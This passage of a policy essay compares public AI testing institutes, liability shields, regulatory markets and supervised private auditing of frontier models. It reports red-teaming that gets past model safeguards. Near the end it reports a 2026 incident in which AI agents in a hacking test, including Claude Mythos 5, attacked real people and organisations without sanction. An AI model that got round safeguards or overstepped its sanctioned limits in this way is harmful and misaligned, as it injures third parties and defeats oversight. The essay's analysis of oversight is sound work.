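4. The harm this prevents matters more than the compensation that some victims lose.

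Legal protection could plausibly give developers a reason to buy assessments. If a developer expects $20 million of claims a year and protection would halve them, a $1 million assessment that secures it would save the developer $10 million in claims. But the reward is small if courts rarely hold developers liable or victims can't prove what caused their injury.

The second is currently the weakest. The Center for Democracy & Technology says there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, so a "heightened standard of care" has no settled meaning. If an IVO mistakenly certifies a dangerous product, the public is worse off than without the scheme, because the product is still dangerous and the threat of lawsuits is weaker.

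The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a continuing reason to be careful. A certificate describes only one version on one date, so legal protection should apply only to the version and the risk that the IVO examined. The protection should also end if the developer withheld relevant information.

Critics mostly object to the fourth premise, because victims could lose their redress. Suppose a certified medical chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a heart drug, and the patient has a stroke that requires $2 million of care. If the developer is immune, the patient's family or health insurer pays, even if certification has halved the number of such cases. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that certification "doesn't mean there's no risk in the system".

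American vaccine law offers one solution. Since 1988, people injured by a covered vaccine have generally had to claim from a public fund before they can sue the manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, which has awarded more than $5 billion. A similar fund for AI could compensate the stroke patient without a lawsuit. It would be harder to run, because chatbots lack the fairly short list of known side effects that vaccines have.

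Connecticut's pilot offers a much weaker benefit, since verification only counts as evidence in some lawsuits and the victim can still argue that the IVO missed something. American courts often let defendants show that they followed industry standards already, so the added benefit may be too small to attract many developers. Stronger protection would create more demand for verification but make it harder for victims to win their cases.

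Stronger protection also gives companies more reason to seek the certificate that is easiest to get. With $10 million a year at stake, a developer would pay extra for a lenient IVO. The Great American AI Act draft limits this by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified are found to lack acceptable safeguards.

The same draft would give legal immunity to the IVOs themselves. A reasonable argument for this is that a small nonprofit could never pay a $1 billion claim and might refuse the work without immunity. But an IVO that victims can't sue has mainly its license and reputation to lose. How much that matters depends on whether the immunity covers reckless work as well as honest mistakes.

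Until IVOs have a track record, Connecticut's approach seems safest, because a bad certificate does limited damage if a court can disregard it. Legislators could later offer more legal protection for risks that IVOs have proved they can measure, such as serious errors in medical summaries.

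## Public testing bodies and the case for private assurance

The British and American governments have used their own staff to test AI models since 2024, long enough to give some idea of how well public testing works.

### AISI and CAISI

Britain's AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff try to make chatbots explain how to build weapons or break into computers, then tell the developer what worked. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They took about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT.

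On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its results six days later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. The published results didn't change the release, because Anthropic had already announced the restriction, but they gave outsiders a reason to believe a warning that might otherwise have looked like advertising.

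There is better evidence that public testers improve safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American institute, CAISI, had found two flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company fixed them within one business day. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards are improving, although AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its staff needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Developers also did a lot of work themselves in that period, so the improvement isn't all due to AISI.

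CAISI has tested models together with AISI, including OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. But its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A director who started in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre (now called CAISSI) has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

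Neither institute can block a release or force a developer to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models before release because it wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, giving AISI another chance to test the models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

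### The June 2026 order and the EU's powers

The US order of June 2026 gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA) instead of CAISI. Several agencies develop secret tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before they release it to what the White House text calls "other trusted partners". Mythos was the model that had alarmed officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

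CAISI doesn't appear in the order. It had recently announced new testing agreements with developers, but was told to take the announcement down, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* describes three camps within the administration. One wanted as little interference as possible, another wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, and the third wanted a voluntary first look, which is roughly what the order provides.

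Thirty days is enough for a decent test of hacking ability, but not for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. If testers find a serious flaw on day 25, the developer has five days to fix it, and can release the model without fixing it because the order rules out compulsory licensing.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the scheme's testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Five weeks later, it had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

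The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can require access. It can evaluate a model if documents don't show whether the provider complies with the AI Act, or if the office's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The office has had these powers only since August, so it is too early to compare its testing with AISI's.

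| Body | Resources | How it gets models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About 100 staff, roughly $80 million a year | Developers volunteer | None |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | Developers volunteer | None |
| NSA-led process (US) | Not public | Developers volunteer, up to 30 days ahead | None |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its evaluation unit | Can demand access | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

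### Four public roles and their conflicts

A public body can do four jobs in AI assurance. It can test models, decide what counts as safe enough, license private auditors and check their work, and provide tests, software and data for others to use.

Organisations that test AI are well suited to supplying methods too, because their staff know which tools are useful. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and has released tools for reading long agent transcripts and for deciding when a test has run long enough. NIST supplies test data that developers can't get elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

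Combining other roles is riskier. The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider can catch the agency's errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models and agencies keep the final decision. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

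It isn't always a problem for one agency to both write rules and test against them. The American road safety agency writes car safety standards, runs crash tests and publishes the data. But if it got a crash test wrong, a carmaker could repeat the test and show the error, which nobody can do with a classified benchmark. The NSA has another conflict of interest, because part of its job is to break into foreign computers, so it may see a model that is good at hacking as an asset.

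A body that both tests models and supervises auditors could have a conflict of interest. If it finds nothing wrong with a model and a private auditor then reports a serious flaw, accepting the report would mean admitting that its own test missed something, and the body controls the auditor's licence. The draft Great American AI Act could create this conflict because, according to Fathom, CAISI would license the private verifiers. The PCAOB avoids it by inspecting financial audits without auditing any companies itself. But supervisors who never test models may gradually lose the ability to judge tests, so lending them staff from a testing institute would help.

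Testing can also conflict with enforcement. Companies may show AISI their unreleased models partly because it can't fine them. If it could, they would probably share less voluntarily, and AISI would need a legal right of access like the AI Office's.

### Regulatory markets

The most developed theory of private oversight would give private firms considerably more power than auditors have. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that existing approaches have either a technical deficit or a democratic one. Legislatures and regulators have a technical deficit because they can't turn general legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. Industry bodies can write technical standards, but this creates a democratic deficit because private companies end up making political choices. For example, an international standards body has published statistical measures of bias in AI,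 although societies normally settle what counts as discrimination through legislation and courts.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark first set out their solution in a 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would decide which outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules, monitor its clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

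Suppose a government decides that software for summarising patients' records may make at most one severe error per 100,000 summaries. It licenses three private regulators. One pays doctors to compare sample summaries with the original records, another develops an AI that checks every summary, and the third makes vendors install its own error filter. Each vendor has to hire one of them but can switch. The government measures the error rates of each regulator's clients and revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients do too badly, but it lets the regulators choose their methods.

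Under this theory, private regulators compete on cost and convenience but not on strictness, since all must achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better ways of checking AI. They want a government to license several regulators in each field, and perhaps limit each one's market share, so that revoking a licence remains practical.

All of this requires the government to measure outcomes. It can count errors in medical summaries, but it can't wait for catastrophes to judge a regulator. If a regulator had ten clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, it would still have about a 90% chance of a year without one. A regulator that halved the risk would have about a 95% chance, so the government could hardly tell the two apart by their records. Hadfield and Clark would also let a government test a regulator's procedures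 by attacking them. For example, officials could try to get help with bioweapons from models the regulator had approved, but they would need staff like AISI's.

### A model of lazy and careful regulators

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study when such a market would make companies safer. In its model, two companies race to develop a new AI system. A company that skips safety work is faster by a factor of *s*, but it may cause a disaster and lose everything. It avoids disaster with probability *p*.

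If the prize is large compared with the cost of safety work, both companies are better off being careful when *ps* is below 1, where *p* is a reckless company's chance of avoiding disaster and *s* is its speed relative to a careful one. But a careful company loses to a reckless one, so both tend to settle on being careful only when *ps* is below 1/3. For example, if skipping safety work makes a company 50% faster, both would be better off being careful once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but they tend to stay reckless until it reaches 78%. These thresholds reflect only the companies' own losses. Including harm to everyone else would make safety worthwhile at much lower risks.

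A good regulator can close this gap. If the risk is 50% and the regulator stops every reckless company it catches, it has to catch them more than a third of the time to tip the balance towards safety.

Whether regulators make this effort depends on how the government pays them. Bova and colleagues assume that companies can see how hard their regulator works and adapt to it. Suppose careful evaluation costs a regulator $1 million more per company than a cursory look.

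| Payment | Regulator is careful | Regulator is lazy |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million for each unsafe company it catches | The company behaves, so the regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million | It catches nobody and breaks even |
| $3 million fee, which it loses if it misses unsafe behaviour | The company behaves and the regulator earns $2 million | The company takes risks and the regulator earns nothing if the government finds out |

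Paying only for catches, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive, therefore rewards laziness. They recommend the second scheme, which they call a vigilant incentive. They found that under this scheme, regulatory markets balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation when the risks were uncertain.

However, the government has to notice what the regulators miss. In the table's second scheme, a lazy regulator keeps its $3 million fee unless the government discovers what it missed, so being careful pays only if the government discovers more than a third of the missed cases. If it discovered only one in ten, the fee would have to exceed $10 million. The model also matches companies with regulators, so it doesn't show what would happen if each company could pick the laziest regulator.

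### The case for private assurance

Most advocates of private assurance want private firms to check AI systems but not to write the rules. Their argument has four premises:

1. Governments lack the skill and speed to check AI systems well.
2. Private firms have both, or will have them once there is a market.
3. Competition between these firms won't reward leniency.
4. Governments can supervise the firms without being equally expert.

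AISI is the main evidence against the claim that governments lack skill and speed. It published results on Mythos within a week, and companies fix flaws it finds. Advocates of private assurance can reply that AISI is exceptional. Most of its staff earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down far more from AI companies. CAISI shows how quickly a public institute can lose its leaders and stop publishing. Its problems come from politics and money, not from public testing itself, but any plan that relies on public testers has to allow for such problems.

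Governments can also write technical requirements quickly. China passed rules for generative AI in 2023, and by 2024 a national standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. As Hadfield and Clark describe, a model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it shouldn't. This is weaker evidence that governments can write good tests, because refusal rates depend heavily on who writes the questions.

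Private evaluators are skilled, and METR's funding commitments over six months came close to AISI's annual budget. But private evaluators hire from the same small group of people as the public institutes and the developers. They also generally lack access to official secrets about weapons and cyberattacks, whereas AISI employs former intelligence staff and works with Britain's security agencies.

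The number of testers needed is a better argument for private firms than their skill. If 5,000 companies each needed a yearly check that took two people one month, the work would require more than 800 full-time staff, or eight times as many as AISI has. No government seems likely to hire that many AI testers soon, but private firms together might.

Private firms have a record of leniency, as credit ratings and Gujarat's pollution audits showed. Hadfield and Clark reply that a private regulator with lenient results would lose its licence. But they also want companies to be able to switch regulators easily, which is how banks put pressure on rating agencies. The threat of losing a licence may outweigh that pressure where the government can measure outcomes, but where it can't, lenient firms will probably do well.

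Even Fathom says that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones for catastrophic risks. This makes sense because auditors have so few frontier AI developers as clients that losing one would hurt their business.

Governments can do some supervision of private auditors without matching their expertise. A supervisor can read an auditor's files, or test the auditor with models that have known flaws, without being able to do the whole audit. But Hadfield and Clark say that governments would need the technical expertise to evaluate outcomes, and Bova and colleagues say that they would need a strong capacity to monitor the market. If ten developers each had two $1 million audits a year, repeating a fifth of them as a check would cost $4 million, or 40% of CAISSI's budget. Private assurance therefore saves a government a lot of work, but the government still needs to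 hire experts.

The case for private assurance is strongest for ordinary products with common, measurable errors. It is much weaker for frontier models, where catastrophic outcomes are hard to measure, auditors have few clients, and governments hold relevant secret information.

### Should the state do the testing?

Former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who created AISI, thinks companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should check their work instead. A state tester has no client to please and doesn't need to make a profit. It can also make its methods free to everyone, while a private firm may prefer to sell them.

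However, state testers can come under political pressure. According to ABC News, some critics have worried since CAISSI's staff began reporting informally to the White House that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Axios reports that the Trump administration has toyed with taking equity stakes in AI companies. If it did, CAISSI would be testing the products of companies the government partly owns.

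Government testers also make mistakes and withhold information. In 2026 AI agents in a routine AISI hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this itself, investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack, and tightened its security. Several AI companies had similar accidents, so the incident doesn't show that private testers are safer. But AISI keeps much of its research private, so the public largely has to trust it to report such incidents.

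Private auditors can lose clients and state testers can lose political support, but rarely for the same reason. If both examine the most dangerous models, a developer or a government will find it harder to hide a bad result.

### False legitimacy and direct rules

Some critics think private audits can do harm by making companies look safer than they are, a problem sometimes called "audit washing". In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit covered only HireVue's assessments for early-career candidates and didn't examine the company's controversial analysis of applicants' faces. An employer who read only the announcement could easily have thought the auditor had approved everything.

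Politicians can require an audit and then claim to have dealt with AI risk, even if the auditor only checks whether a company follows a plan it wrote itself. Critics would prefer legislators to specify directly what developers must and mustn't do.

Direct rules work well when people agree on the hazard and know how to prevent it. Several of the break-ins of 2026 happened because a hacking test had an internet connection it shouldn't have had. A rule requiring such tests to run on isolated systems would have addressed this without anyone measuring catastrophic risk. A rule against a model deceiving its developer is much harder to write, because nobody knows a reliable way to prevent such deception.

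Direct rules also need someone to check compliance. Hadfield and Clark point out that the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836. But boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress made tests compulsory and created a corps of federal inspectors. The critics' strongest point is that an audit is worth little if the company sets the standard. A legislature can fix that by writing the standard itself, while still using private auditors.

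### Is voluntary action enough?

Defenders of voluntary action can point out that nobody forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos or OpenAI to fix the flaws CAISI found. AISI also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it has tested the systems that some frontier companies use internally to monitor their AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the June order, which is entirely voluntary, "gets the balance right". Developers have commercial reasons to cooperate, since a serious accident would hurt their sales. Voluntary schemes can also change as quickly as the models do.

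All of this shows that companies will cooperate when it suits them. But the public most needs a test when the developer would rather avoid one, for instance because a rival is about to launch. The White House's request in September also showed that voluntary access can end for reasons unrelated to safety. The September accord has the same weakness, because the administration hasn't said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

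Some companies don't think voluntary action is enough either. Fathom quotes Anthropic's policy framework as saying that "self-assessment is not enough".

### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues propose a hybrid in which private firms and nonprofits audit frontier developers and a public-interest body oversees the auditors. This "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, so political choices would remain with the government. The body itself could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would, they hope, adapt as quickly as the private sector.

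These auditors would check developers' claims and practices against the developers' own policies, the law and industry best practices. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, they couldn't fine their clients or write rules for them.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" if its standards are weak or fall behind the technology. They also want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without losing quality, which is difficult because new auditors need experienced people to train them. To increase demand, they suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, particularly in health and defence.

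The hybrid also depends on what happens after a model fails an audit. Fathom compares three proposals. Anthropic's would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Under the Great American AI Act draft, attorneys general would have to go to court. OpenAI's proposal would give the government only an advisory role. If the government can only advise, a developer could pay for an excellent audit, fail it, and still release the model.

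The supervisor also needs protection from politics. CAISSI's experience suggests the supervisor shouldn't depend on a yearly budget from a government it may embarrass. The PCAOB gets its money from fees on listed companies and brokers, which helps, but the SEC appoints its board. In 2021 the SEC removed the PCAOB's chair, and in 2025 another chair resigned at the SEC's request.

Finally, the supervisor needs a way to find out what auditors miss, and public testers would be most useful for this. AISI could test a few of the models that private auditors had approved. If an auditor spent three months on a model's safeguards and AISI then broke them in six hours, the supervisor would know to read that auditor's files first. Without tests like these, it would learn about many bad audits only after an accident.
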